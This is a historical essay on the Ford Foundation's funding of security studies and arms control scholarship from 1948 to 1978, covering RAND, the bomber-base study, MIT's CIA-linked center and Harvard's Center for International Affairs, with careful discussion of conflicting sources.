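# The Ford Foundation and the making of security studies and arms control scholarship, 1948–1978

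## The Ford Foundation and the study of war after 1945

The Ford Foundation is a private American charity that the carmaker Henry Ford and his son Edsel set up in Michigan in 1936. After the Second World War it became the richest foundation in the United States, and between 1948 and 1978 it paid for part of the research, training and meetings from which the academic study of war and nuclear weapons grew. The armed services and the intelligence agencies also paid for much similar research, older foundations had begun funding such work earlier, and some of the scholars would probably have written about the bomb whoever supported them. It is therefore unclear how much difference Ford's money made, and much of the evidence is in the foundation's own records.

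### Four terms

Security studies is the academic study of war, military force and how states protect themselves. Its scholars study, for example, whether bombers parked on a few exposed airfields would tempt an enemy to strike first. In Britain the subject is called strategic studies.

Arms control means limits or understandings between adversaries that aim to make war less likely or less destructive. It does not have to reduce the number of weapons. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line, the "hotline", so that their leaders could reach each other quickly in a crisis, but neither side gave up any warheads. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in its own right, as in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, under which states agreed to destroy their germ weapons and make no more. Officials often used the two terms interchangeably, but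 the difference mattered to people in the field. A supporter of arms control could favor building a new missile if it was harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which a supporter of disarmament could hardly do.

Patronage is financial support that also gives the supporter some influence over who works on what. If a foundation offers a university ten fellowships to study Soviet defense policy and none to study medieval history, in a few years there will be more experts on Soviet defense policy, even though the foundation has told no student what to conclude.

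### Who paid before Ford

In the 1940s, money for the study of war came mainly from two older foundations and the armed services. The Rockefeller Foundation supported international relations at Yale, and the Carnegie Corporation paid for Harvard's Russian Research Center, which opened in 1948. The Army Air Forces started Project RAND in 1946 to study future weapons and strategy.

The Yale group included Bernard Brodie, who edited *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), one of the first books on what the atomic bomb meant for strategy. Yale's president came to dislike research so closely tied to policy. In 1951, the group moved to Princeton with Rockefeller support, and many of the Yale professors joined the faculty there. As a patron, Rockefeller had not invented the group's questions and could not make Yale welcome research on them, but it could keep the scholars together elsewhere.

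By then, foundations were also used to working alongside the government. In *Democracia e bem-estar social segundo a militância liberal-democrata*, a critical study of Ford's early international plans, the Brazilian historian Wanderson Chaves (2009) traces this practice to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, when the State Department began to use the big foundations as unofficial instruments of American diplomacy. Ford joined this arrangement late, with far more money than the earlier foundations.

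### From Detroit charity to largest foundation

Edsel Ford started the Ford Foundation with a gift of $25,000. Its charter allowed it to spend on "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", according to *Ford Foundation*, the Rockefeller Archive Center's guide to the foundation's papers. In practice it supported the Detroit area and the family's own causes. The foundation's timeline of its first 70 years lists a $1.1 million grant in 1940 to the Edison Institute, now the Henry Ford Museum.

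Tax law explains why such a small charity later became so rich. According to Chaves, the Revenue Act of 1935 raised the tax on the part of a fortune above $50 million to around 70 percent but left gifts to charity exempt. The Fords could avoid most of that tax by giving the foundation shares in the Ford Motor Company, and because those shares were nonvoting, the family kept control of the firm. The family transferred blocks of stock from 1937 onward. Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made the foundation the largest in the country.

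Estimates of the foundation's wealth depend on how its shares in the Ford Motor Company are valued. Chaves gives about $417 million at the turn of the 1950s, more than Carnegie's $170 million and Rockefeller's $122 million combined. But the journalist Dwight Macdonald explained in *How Much and Who* (1956), the opening chapter of his book on the foundation, that $417 million was only a book value for tax purposes. Using the carmaker's earnings, he estimated the true figure in 1955 at $2.5 billion or more, over half of what all other American foundations owned together.

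Spending is a more reliable measure. Ford gave away $24 million in 1950 and almost $68 million in 1954. Macdonald reckoned that the 1954 sum was four times what Rockefeller normally spent in a year and ten times what Carnegie spent. About $18 million of it went to international programs, roughly as much as Rockefeller spent on everything. Only a small part of that could have gone to the study of war, but even this was a large sum for a handful of university departments.

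### The Gaither report

The foundation had no plan for such an income, so in 1948 Henry Ford II, Edsel's son and the head of both the company and the foundation, asked a committee to work out how to use it. Its chairman was H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer who also chaired the new RAND Corporation. Karl Compton, the president of MIT and a Ford trustee, had introduced Gaither to Ford.

Seven specialists worked under Gaither, each in charge of a field such as economics, medicine or political science. They and their staff consulted more than a thousand people, including university presidents, generals, trade unionists and United Nations officials. They condensed the results into 22 special reports, and then into one general report of about 140 pages, which the committee delivered in November 1949. The trustees accepted it in September 1950, and the foundation stopped operating as a local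 Michigan charity.

The committee proposed five areas of work: the establishment of peace, the strengthening of democracy, the strengthening of the economy, education in a democratic society, and individual behavior and human relations, which became the Behavioral Sciences Program. It put peace first because it regarded war as the main threat to human welfare. It traced war to poverty, disease, racial conflict, political oppression and the American public's ignorance of the rest of the world. It did not think relieving poverty would be enough to prevent war, since states also fight over power, but it still made economic development the chief democratic goal.

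In Chaves's summary, the foundation was to work for peace by taking an active part in world affairs, collecting information abroad that the State Department could use, advising the American government and the United Nations on military and security questions, and training political leaders and officials, above all for poorer countries. Only the advice on military questions comes close to security studies. The subject was part of Ford's plans from the beginning, but so was a great deal else. During the tenure of Ford's first national president, a report in Time's *Education* pages described the foundation's foreign spending, about a third of the total, as a private version of Point Four, President Truman's program of technical aid to poor countries. A few years later, the Harvard Crimson described the foundation's five areas and summed up the first as "the promotion of international understanding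 and world peace".

Historians disagree about whose purposes the committee was serving. Chaves reads its proposals as a plan to align the foundation with American foreign policy, and he sees in them a wish to do abroad what law and domestic politics kept the government from doing itself. He acknowledges the more common, milder view that Ford and the State Department believed in the same things and did not need to run operations together, but he is not convinced by it. Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report*, a summary from the German Historical Institute, contains no such suspicion and lists programs to give policy makers research in a variety of fields among the committee's proposals. In both accounts, the committee expected officials to use the research that Ford paid for, which matters for security studies.

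### Presidents and programs

Four presidents ran the foundation between the Gaither report and the end of the 1970s. Paul Hoffman, who had administered the Marshall Plan, served from November 1950 to March 1953. (Sources differ on when he started. Chaves notes that, according to the foundation's annual report for 1951, the trustees elected him in December 1950, to take office on January 1, 1951.) Gaither, who had designed the foundation's program, succeeded him and served until October 1956. Henry Heald, previously the chancellor of New York University, followed and stayed until December 1965. McGeorge Bundy, who had been a dean at Harvard and then national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, was president from March 1966 to May 1979.

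Under these men, the foundation funded the study of war largely through two programs with confusingly similar names. The Ford Foundation's *Annual Report 1965* (1965) describes the state of both programs at the end of Heald's presidency.

International Training and Research, under John B. Howard, mainly funded American universities. Its headings included area and international research, language study, international legal studies and fellowships. The foundation counted it as a domestic program despite the program's name, because the people it trained were mostly at American institutions. International Affairs, under Shepard Stone, counted as an international program. Stone had been a *New York Times* correspondent and then an official in occupied Germany, and his program's headings leaned toward Europe: Atlantic cooperation, international education and culture, and Western relations with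 Eastern Europe. Roughly speaking, a professor would go to Howard for money to train graduate students in foreign affairs, and to Stone for money to bring American and European defense experts together.

Neither program had a heading for war, weapons or arms control in 1965. Anyone totaling Ford's spending on these subjects has to pick out individual grants from broader categories, and two careful people could easily reach different totals. Bundy made the counting harder in 1966 by regrouping the grant programs into two large divisions, National Affairs and International. Ford had no separate program for international security and arms control until 1973, 24 years after the Gaither committee had put peace at the top of its list. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls that program Ford's "most concerted effort" on disarmament and nuclear issues.

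### What a grant list can show

An entry in a list of grants normally gives an amount, a recipient and a stated purpose. Macdonald went through the 182 grants of 1954 and found, for instance, $194,400 for a committee of the National Research Council to study how people behave in floods, fires and explosions, and $15,000 for Stanford scholars to consider "the rejection of leadership opportunities in British politics". With enough entries, one can see which universities Ford favored and when it entered and left a subject.

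Ford's grant figures need to be read with care. Ford often committed several years' money at once, so a single large entry may represent five years of modest support. It also gave large sums to intermediaries. The biggest grant of 1954, $25 million, went to the Fund for the Advancement of Education, a body that Ford had created and that made its own grants, which Ford's list does not show. Other grants were listed as general support. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York society for the discussion of foreign policy, received $1.5 million that year under that description, so the list does not show what the council studied with the money.

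A list of grants does not show whose idea each one was, which is what matters most in judging patronage. The printed entry would be the same whether a professor had written to Ford with a plan, a Ford officer had gone looking for a professor, or the government had suggested the project. At least once, a government agency did draw up suggestions. Chaves found a memorandum of April 1951 in which Max Millikan, an economist who was then an assistant director of the CIA, told the agency's director what kinds of projects "we would like to see the Ford Foundation support". These included university research and training on countries such as India, Indonesia and Iraq, and a close analysis of Soviet statistics. Ford later spent heavily on the study of foreign regions, but the memorandum does not prove that the CIA caused any of those grants, since the Gaither committee had wanted much the same thing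 two years earlier. A grant listed as "area studies" could therefore have originated with a professor, a Ford officer, the Gaither committee or the CIA.

The lists also leave out rejected proposals. According to Macdonald, in the mid-1950s six vice-presidents and the foundation's secretary met three times a week to vote on proposals in every field, Gaither accepted or rejected their recommendations, and the trustees made the final decision. A proposal could be rejected at any of these stages, but the annual report recorded only those that were approved. The published grants therefore can't show whether Ford rejected far more proposals on disarmament than on deterrence, or the reverse. Scholars who never applied because they had heard what Ford liked and disliked are even harder to find.

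Some of this silence may have been deliberate. Chaves reads the Gaither committee as advising the foundation's leaders to prefer private and confidential channels, and not to disclose why they supported research on contested subjects.

The archives fill part of the gap. The Rockefeller Archive Center holds the grant files and the correspondence and reports of Ford's officers. The *James W. Armsey Papers* at the University of Notre Dame Archives, from a Ford official who worked for Heald, include Requests for Grant Action, the internal papers in which staff made the case for a grant. These can show who first raised an idea and what the officers hoped to get from it, though staff wrote them to win approval and had little reason to dwell on doubts. The foundation also occasionally reviewed the results of its funding, as in a ten-page Ford Foundation review (1975) of the effects of International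 Training and Research grants on universities. Papers like these make it possible to say something about influence, but when only the printed entry for a grant survives, one can safely conclude only that Ford provided the money.

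## RAND and MIT's Center for International Studies: Ford money beside military and CIA money

The government was already paying the researchers Ford supported at the RAND Corporation and at MIT's Center for International Studies. The Air Force was RAND's main customer, and the CIA helped finance the MIT center. The two cases therefore raise the question of what private money could do for the study of war and foreign policy that government money could not.

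### How RAND left the aircraft business

Project RAND began at the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica, California. General Hap Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the war, and the service paid Douglas to house them. According to RAND's *Our History*, their first assignment was to design a "world-circling spaceship", or satellite, in three weeks. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a short history from a professional society for operations research, dates the Douglas contract to December 1945 and the satellite report to May 1946.

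The arrangement was awkward because Douglas sold aircraft to the same service that wanted RAND's advice on aircraft. In February 1948 the Air Force's chief of staff approved a plan to turn the project into an independent nonprofit. The RAND Corporation was founded on May 14 and took over the Air Force contract from Douglas on November 1.

RAND's charter, quoted in a RAND survey of its research over the decades, states almost the same purposes as the Ford Foundation's, but adds "and security of the United States of America" after "public welfare". Charities often used such wording, so the resemblance may mean nothing, but the added phrase describes the difference between the two bodies fairly well.

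### Ford's loan and Rowan Gaither

The new corporation had a contract but little cash, and contractors usually have to pay their staff before the government's payments arrive. Ford solved this problem in 1948 by lending RAND money without interest and guaranteeing a further loan from a private bank.

Sources disagree on the amount. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, has published two accounts. In one, Ford's loan and the guaranteed bank loan together gave RAND $1 million in operating capital, and Ford expanded its loan in 1952 so that RAND could widen its research. In the other, *RAND Corporation*, the interest-free loan alone was $1 million and the guarantee was extra. SourceWatch's *RAND Corporation*, a critical profile, quotes a claim that Ford gave RAND $1 million in 1952 alone.

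Ford may have started with a smaller sum in 1948 and raised it to $1 million in 1952, and later writers may have combined the two steps. All three accounts are secondary, and settling the matter would require Ford's own loan papers. It is also unclear whether the 1952 money was a loan or a gift. The accounts do indicate that Ford extended credit to RAND when RAND became independent, and that Ford's total support had reached roughly $1 million by 1952.

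Gaither, the lawyer who designed Ford's postwar program, was also prominent at RAND. Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND in the 1960s, remembered him as "one of the men who started RAND" in an interview from the Columbia Oral History Research Office (2006), though in the same interview he wrongly guessed that the original contract had gone to Lockheed. All About Biz's *rand corporation* (2011), a blog and not a strong source, lists Gaither as chairman from 1949 to 1959 and again in 1960–61. If those dates are right, he chaired RAND throughout his time as Ford's president.

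Critics have emphasized this overlap. Paul Hoffman was Ford's president until March 1953, so the passage that SourceWatch quotes is wrong to say that RAND's chairman also held that post in 1952, the year of the $1 million. But the same passage reports that the Reece Committee, a congressional investigation of foundations in the 1950s, counted three trustees whom RAND shared with Ford, and two each whom it shared with Carnegie and Rockefeller. RAND clearly had friends at Ford, which helps explain why Ford was willing to take the risk. It does not show that Ford chose what RAND studied, because the money was working capital and was not tied to any particular study.

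### The bomber-base study

RAND became known for systems analysis, the comparison of whole weapons systems or policies by modeled cost and effect. Its study of bomber bases is an example. In 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters planners, asked RAND about bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers that would attack the Soviet Union in a nuclear war. Albert Wohlstetter led a small team that briefed the Air Force on its results in 1953. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), the full report, followed in April 1954 with an Air Force contract number at the front.

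SAC's main bomber, the B-47, could not reach the Soviet industrial heartland from American bases and return without refueling. It could attack targets up to about 1,750 nautical miles away, but the heartland was between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from those bases. The team started from a plan under which the Air Force would have about 1,600 B-47s in 1956. Most would stay on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime, and when war broke out the combat-ready wings would move to about 70 bases overseas.

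In comparing locations for those bases, Wohlstetter's team looked beyond construction costs to four distances: from the base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defenses, to its supplies, and to the airfields from which the Soviets could attack it. Improving one distance can worsen another. A base near the Soviet border, for example, shortens missions but is within easy reach of Soviet bombers.

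The team compared four systems:

| System | How the B-47s would reach their targets | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | They would fly from bases near the Soviet Union | Middling against a light Soviet attack, very expensive against a heavy one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | They would fly from overseas bases farther back | Worst of the four |
| American bases with air refueling | Tankers would refuel them in flight | Much less vulnerable, but very expensive |
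| American bases with ground refueling | They would land briefly overseas to refuel | Best of the four |

The team judged each system mainly by what it would cost to destroy a given set of Soviet industrial targets, or 80 percent of them in several of the calculations. That cost included bombers, tankers, bases and defenses, as well as the bombers the United States could expect to lose in the air or on the ground. The team also calculated how many targets each system could destroy on the same budget, and the differences between systems were larger by this measure.

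The analysis began with how distance raised costs. Tankers could extend the B-47's reach, but each bomber needed more of them as the distance grew. At 3,600 nautical miles the system cost three times as much as at the bomber's unrefueled radius, and at 5,200 ten times as much. Refueling on the ground was far cheaper, and in one comparison a campaign with air refueling cost 3.2 times as much as one with ground refueling. A base used only for refueling added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of buying and running a wing of B-47s in the United States, whereas basing the wing overseas raised its peacetime cost by more than 50 percent.

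The team then modeled a Soviet first strike. It estimated that a single mass raid with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on American bases in 1956. With adequate warning, the loss fell below 20 percent, because most of the aircraft could take off in time. Bombers on overseas bases would seldom have time to take off. Five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar cover was poor, and a small number of bombs could destroy most of the force there.

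Counting the bombers that would be lost on the ground made extra defenses for overseas bases look like good value, even though they left less money for bombers. The team priced one package that included more radar, more interceptors and protection against blast. It raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30 percent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent. On a fixed budget, the Air Force would have about 23 percent fewer bombers before a Soviet attack and about 54 percent more after it.

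Even so, the team preferred to base the B-47s in the United States rather than overseas. The bombers would leave their bases on warning and spend only two or three hours at a time at refueling stops near Soviet territory. The team admitted that nobody had reliable knowledge of what the Soviets would be able to do in 1956, so it looked for a system that would work under a wide range of guesses. The Soviets could respond to twice as many operating bases with twice as many bombs, and to blast protection for aircraft with bigger bombs. They would find it harder to counter a system that kept the bombers away from overseas bases most of the time.

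The study's influence is hard to judge. According to the report, the Air Force was already moving toward the recommended system and had adopted refueling bases for some of its bomber wings. The team had been briefing the Air Force for some time by then, so it may have been partly responsible for the change.

### What the method leaves out

The study took the purpose of the bombing as given. *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis*, a RAND paper from the same line of work, acknowledges this openly. The base researchers could work out which targets a particular bomber could reach from particular bases, but this left open "what SAC might accomplish thereby for the conduct of war". They expected another group to deal with objectives. This division of work is reasonable, but it means that a system can be the cheapest way of destroying 80 percent of a target list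 even if destroying the list would be pointless or monstrous. The comparison counted dollars, aircraft and industrial targets, but not the people who lived around those targets.

Wohlstetter and colleagues also left out the costs of the Army, the Navy, and economic and military aid to allies, because they did not think these should be charged to an air-base system. Much of that spending would presumably have gone on anyway. But if Washington gave a country aid partly in return for airfields, leaving out the aid made overseas bases look cheaper than they were. That would have favored the overseas refueling stops that the team preferred to a system based entirely in the United States and supported by tankers. The report treated politics mostly as a risk that some sites might become unavailable, and the wide choice of sites as insurance against that risk.

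Some omissions were easy to repair. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) pointed out in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that most of RAND's formal studies of bombing campaigns had ignored their exact timing, though the Air Force cared about it a great deal. Bombers based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same bombers based at home. The 1954 report considered timing and found that a ground-refueled force could finish its campaign at least as quickly as any other.

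Other considerations are harder to fit into a cost comparison. The team suggested that SAC's bombers should leave their bases automatically when radar picked up enough unidentified aircraft, with the threshold set low enough to trigger this two or three times a year as an exercise. For the United States, this was an inexpensive precaution. It is less clear how Soviet commanders would have interpreted it if they had learned of it during a crisis. Arms control scholars came to care about strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. The bomber study thoroughly examined how to keep the Soviets from gaining by a first strike, but not whether an American force designed for the greatest destructive power might make Moscow worry that the United States could gain by one.

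The answer was also good for only a few years. In February 1954, two months before the full report came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviets might have such missiles by the end of the decade. RAND kept working on the problem for decades, and Vick and Ashby review its research on attacking and defending air bases from 1951 to 2020 in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*.

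### How independent was RAND?

RAND's defenders stress its freedom. Philanthropy Roundtable describes 200 researchers with wide latitude to study anything from aerodynamics to psychology, without the usual government bureaucracy, and RAND calls its approach "strictly nonpartisan, rigorously analytic". The bomber study gives this view some support, since Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force, which was funding the work, that the service's own recent plan would leave most of its bombers exposed to destruction on the ground.

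The Air Force had asked for RAND's advice, which was about how to do better what the Air Force already meant to do. RAND also openly took a side in the Cold War. In *RAND*, a talk to Harvard Business School alumni about the corporation's history and aims, Goldstein (1961) put the survival of "our way of life" first among its goals. SourceWatch quotes critics who place RAND at the center of a covert foreign policy that foundations helped to build. Their evidence is mainly RAND's classified research and the trustees it shared with the foundations. This shows that a small group of people ran several powerful institutions, but it does not show that Ford's support hid anything. The Air Force's sponsorship was publicly known, and RAND's name had come from an Air Force project.

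Ford's credit thus gave RAND independence mainly from Douglas. The Air Force contract continued, and researchers who depended on it were unlikely to tell the service regularly that it did not need bombers. The 1952 money more plausibly influenced what RAND studied, since it was meant to broaden RAND's research, presumably into subjects that the Air Force had less reason to fund. The bomber study was entirely a government commission.

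### Project Troy and the MIT center

By 1950 the Soviet Union was jamming the Voice of America, the American government's foreign broadcasting service, and the State Department asked MIT for help. The MIT center grew out of the resulting project, code-named Project Troy. MIT's president, James Killian, and its dean of humanities and social studies, John Burchard, brought together a group that included professors from Harvard and elsewhere. Cold War Vignettes (2026), a history blog, explains that the project needed people who studied societies as well as engineers, because someone had to decide what to broadcast, to whom, and to what effect.

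The group's report to the secretary of state, "Project Troy, Perforating the Iron Curtain", was dated February 1, 1951. The project also led to the Center for International Studies, often called CENIS, a permanent center at MIT with CIA funding where scholars from different disciplines would work on foreign policy. It opened in 1951.

Max Millikan, who directed MIT's Center for International Studies from 1952 to 1969, had written the CIA's 1951 memorandum on what Ford should support. According to the center's *History*, its researchers did extensive field work in Italy and in two of the countries the memorandum had named, India and Indonesia. Ford funded the center's research on economic development and on international communication, the study of how information and opinion spread within and between countries.

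Ford's funding of Millikan's research may have been roughly a single plan, in which he suggested the subject to Ford as a CIA official, moved to a university and then received Ford's money to study it. But Millikan was a development economist who would have wanted to study poor countries anyway, and the Gaither committee had already pointed Ford in that direction, so it is hard to say whose idea the research was.

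Ford's share of the center's income is also hard to establish. The center's own history leaves out both Ford and the CIA. Critics of the arrangement estimate that government money, often not publicly acknowledged, made up more than 75 percent of the annual budget of the program that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool ran at the center. If that is even roughly right, Ford contributed much less than the government to Pool's program.

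The center's research moved toward Ford's interests over time. Its early work included a large study of the Soviet Union under the economist Walt Rostow, who was not a Soviet specialist. After the study appeared as *The Dynamics of Soviet Society*, the center gave up Soviet research and concentrated on economic development. But Ford may not have caused the change. A sudden shift in domestic Cold War politics had made Soviet research harder, and MIT had its own ideas, dating from the late 1940s, about how to organize its academic work.

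### Richard Bissell's project on American strategy

Ford also paid for work at MIT that came much closer to security studies. Richard Bissell, an economist who had helped run the Marshall Plan, joined Ford's staff in January 1952. Soon afterward he worked with Paul Nitze and Frank Nash on NSC-141, a government paper on how to divide resources among the country's security programs. Bissell called it "the Truman administration's last will and testament" on national security, according to the guide to the Eisenhower Library's *Richard M. Bissell Jr. Papers*.

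Bissell then used what he had learned to write "Notes on U.S. Strategy", a paper on American military, political and economic policy in the atomic age. It examined the strengths and weaknesses of threatening to answer an attack with devastating retaliation, and possible alternatives to that strategy. Bissell's main argument was that the United States had prepared for a planned Soviet invasion of Western Europe or Japan, when Communist-led revolutions in the weaker states of Asia, Africa and Latin America were the greater threat. He thought American strategy was poorly suited to dealing with these revolutions.

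This helps to explain why Ford's spending on development is hard to separate from its interest in security. If revolution in poor countries was the chief threat, then a study of the Indian economy was, in a sense, a study of American defense. People at the MIT center thought similarly. Its founders believed that American foreign policy depended on understanding newly developing countries, and in the 1950s Millikan and Rostow pressed the Eisenhower administration to base foreign aid on theories of development. A reader who does not accept Bissell's premise will count much less of Ford's spending at MIT as support for the study of war.

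The project was housed in Bissell's office, Richard M. Bissell & Associates. The office had Ford's support, but the Eisenhower Library describes MIT as financing it, which probably means that Ford's money passed through the institute's accounts. The office produced papers from October 1952 to November 1953, and its files include a progress report on a "Project on the International Position of the United States". The diplomat George Kennan also wrote notes for a Ford project in 1951–52, on subjects such as utopian tendencies in American foreign policy. Both men could get a hearing in Washington without Ford, but Ford could give them time to write about the whole of American strategy outside any one department. Bissell resigned from Ford in 1954 and went to the CIA.

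### Security studies arrive at MIT

For most of the 1950s the center did little of what people would now call security studies. In 1958 a committee on the future of the social sciences at MIT, headed by Millikan, recommended new work on defense and arms control. Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official, organized graduate seminars on military force and arms control in 1960, and the center joined Harvard in sponsoring an arms control seminar that fall. In 1961 William Kaufmann came from RAND and started a seminar series on defense budgets. He began teaching university students the ways of thinking he had learned at RAND.

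Ford's grants of the early 1950s had supported this only indirectly, by helping to sustain a center that was used to working with engineers, economists and officials and was ready to take up arms control when its director decided that MIT should.

### The CIA connection comes out

The CIA's role became public in the 1960s. The journalists David Wise and Thomas Ross wrote about the agency's support for the center in *The Invisible Government* (1964), and the *New York Times* published a series of articles on the CIA in April 1966. The agency apparently watched the reaction on campus, since a memorandum dated April 28 is titled "An MIT Opinion of the New York Times Articles on CIA" (CIA, 1966). That year the center decided to stop taking CIA contracts.

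Some members of Congress were angry that nobody had told them about such arrangements. One complained in a speech in the Congressional Record that Congress did not know how many studies of foreign aid and Latin America had come from scholars subsidized by the CIA, the Defense Department or the government's aid agency. The speaker, who did not mention MIT, warned readers to beware of any university study unless they knew who had paid for the center or professor behind it.

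MIT took much longer to address the general question of its relations with the intelligence agencies. A special committee published an interim report on the subject in 1979, 13 years after the center had given up its CIA contracts. An editor's note to MIT Tech Talk's *The CIA on American Campuses* (1979), which reprints parts of the report, calls MIT the latest in a growing line of universities to reexamine the subject.

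The center's defenders can point out that it never hid its general purpose. MIT News states that MIT created it to help the United States in the Cold War, and Millikan urged its scholars to be useful to policy makers. They wrote more than 100 books while he was director, and in 1965 they formed the core of MIT's new political science department. On this view, Ford's money let them do open, civilian research that an intelligence agency would have had little reason to support for long.

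Critics reply that the openness was useful to the CIA. Few Indian officials would have given interviews or statistics to researchers they knew worked for a center that took CIA money, but a center with Ford grants and MIT's name looked like an ordinary academic enterprise. The research may have been honest, and nothing in this record shows that the CIA dictated the conclusions of studies that Ford paid for. But the people who answered the researchers' questions and read their books didn't know about the CIA's interest, so they couldn't take it into account. At RAND, anyone could see that the Air Force was paying and discount the results accordingly. The charge that Ford lent respectability to secret work is therefore much stronger against the MIT center than against RAND, even though RAND did far more work on weapons.

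## University centers for international affairs: Harvard, Columbia and the large grants of 1959–1965

Harvard's Center for International Affairs opened in 1958, seven years after the MIT center and in the same city. Its director said that it had never taken money from the CIA, and by the mid-1960s Ford was its largest supporter. The effects of Ford's money as the main source of support are therefore easier to see at Harvard than at MIT. In these years Ford also gave a few universities many millions of dollars for "international studies", a phrase that covered Chinese history, African languages and law as well as nuclear strategy.

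### Bowie's center

The center began indirectly with an offer from Ford. According to *In Theory and In Practice*, David Atkinson's short history of what is now the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs, the foundation proposed in 1953 to pay for a study of the behavioral sciences at Harvard. A faculty committee followed in 1954. In early 1956 McGeorge Bundy, then dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, gathered a few professors to carry out the committee's recommendations, and they wrote a second report, entirely about creating a new research center. It was people at Harvard who turned the discussion toward war and foreign policy, which Ford's offer had not been about.

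In 1957 Bundy recruited Robert Bowie to head Harvard's new international center, and Bowie resigned as assistant secretary of state for policy planning to take the job (Gwertzman, *Bowie Will Head New International Center*). Bowie had taught at Harvard Law School and, according to the Harvard Gazette (2013), had been general counsel to John McCloy, the American high commissioner in occupied Germany. Henry Kissinger, who became associate director, had directed a study of nuclear weapons and foreign policy at the Council on Foreign Relations and already ran Harvard's Defense Studies Program. The other two permanent members were economists, Edward Mason, who worked on poor countries, and Thomas Schelling, who worked on bargaining and conflict.

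Bowie wanted research on long-range problems. In his founding charter, he described communism as only one of several forces unsettling the old international system, along with the new states emerging from the European empires. He laid out five fields: Europe, the development of poorer countries, military force and arms control, international organizations, and East Asia. Security was only one of the five, though two of the four founders were already known for their work on it.

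Ford's first grant was modest. The foundation gave $1 million to be split between the center and the Graduate School of Public Administration, according to The Harvard Crimson's *International Center Aided by Ford Fund*. The center could spend $100,000 of its half on running costs over five years. The rest went toward endowing two professorships, for which Harvard had to find the remaining money. If the center spread the $100,000 evenly, it covered about 15 percent of the first year's budget of $129,527. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences made the largest contribution that year, $56,000.

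### The officials who could not be spared

Bowie's favorite idea was the Fellows program, in which senior officials from the United States and abroad would spend an academic year at the center, talk with the professors, and go home with better ideas. Twelve came in the first year. The 1960–61 group included a Japanese diplomat, civil servants from India and Indonesia, and a South Korean general who had chaired his country's joint chiefs of staff.

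Bowie had hoped for a significant effect on policy, but by the mid-1960s his colleagues no longer thought this was achievable. "I think the goal was chimerical," Mason told the student journalist Jones in *Harvard's International Affairs Center*, an account from the 1966–67 academic year. Governments could not spare their leading policy makers for six or eight months, so they sent capable but less senior officials.

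The center's spending on research grew from $29,000 in 1958–59 to $761,000 in 1966–67, while its spending on the Fellows grew only from $31,000 to $60,000. In 1965–66 it published 13 books and 113 articles. It gave no degrees and taught no courses for credit, but it paid part of the salaries of about 15 professors so that they could teach less. It also brought in about 30 outside researchers for stays of six months to two years, including one from the staff of RAND.

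By 1965–66 the university was providing offices and maintenance but none of the center's $995,000 annual budget. Ford provided $515,000 of it through Harvard, and federal agencies provided $204,000. The center had signed its first federal contract only about two years earlier. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid for a study of Sino-Soviet relations and arms control, and the Defense Department paid for one on whether an international agreement could stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The other two federal projects that Jones mentions were on economic programming and modernization. Schelling, the acting director that year, said that the center accepted no classified contracts and worked for the government only where their research interests coincided.

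Schelling did not think foundation money was much purer than government money. Either could constrain a research organization, he said, because the hope of another grant could influence its conclusions, its choice of subjects and "the people it attracts". This was unusually frank from someone whose center relied on Ford money at the time, and it is close to the definition of patronage given earlier.

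### How development overtook security

Most of the new research concerned development and modernization, which received $477,000 of the $761,000 for 1966–67. Hollis Chenery, for example, was building a method for judging foreign aid, and Alex Inkeles was studying how factory work changed people's attitudes. Security research was a smaller part of the program. Schelling led a project on the theory of conflict and the uses of military force, Morton Halperin had started one on the military role of Communist China, and the center ran an arms control seminar jointly with MIT.

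The center also housed the Development Advisory Service, which sent economists to work inside foreign governments. It grew out of an office that Mason and Ford set up in Pakistan in 1954. A $750,000 grant from Ford made it permanent, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Center Aids Countries on Economic Problem*. Its teams were supposed to "work themselves out of a job" by training local planners. By 1966–67 it had 38 resident advisers in six countries. It had spent $1,279,000 the year before, more than the rest of the center combined.

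Schelling said that the shift toward development "has not been deliberate". Three of the four founders had worked mainly on Atlantic questions, diplomacy and Eastern Europe, but the five senior professors who joined them were all chiefly interested in development. Although Harvard chose those professors, Ford had been paying for Mason's advisers since before the center existed. Scholars of development could see that there was money for the subject, so Ford's preferences could matter even if it instructed no one.

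### The grants of 1959 and 1965

Ford made its large institutional grants in two rounds. *Spending $12.5 Million*, a Harvard Crimson editorial of January 1965, dates Harvard's first grant to late 1959, while Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, dated it to 1960. The grant was very probably part of the $15.1 million that, according to Time's *Look East*, was for the study of non-Western countries. Harvard received $5.6 million of that money, Columbia $5.5 million and the University of California $4 million.

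The editorial complained that nobody had thought much about how to use this money. Existing research centers "merely queued up in the bread line" and took enough for five years. As far as anyone could remember, Harvard had made little effort to find out where its international research was weak.

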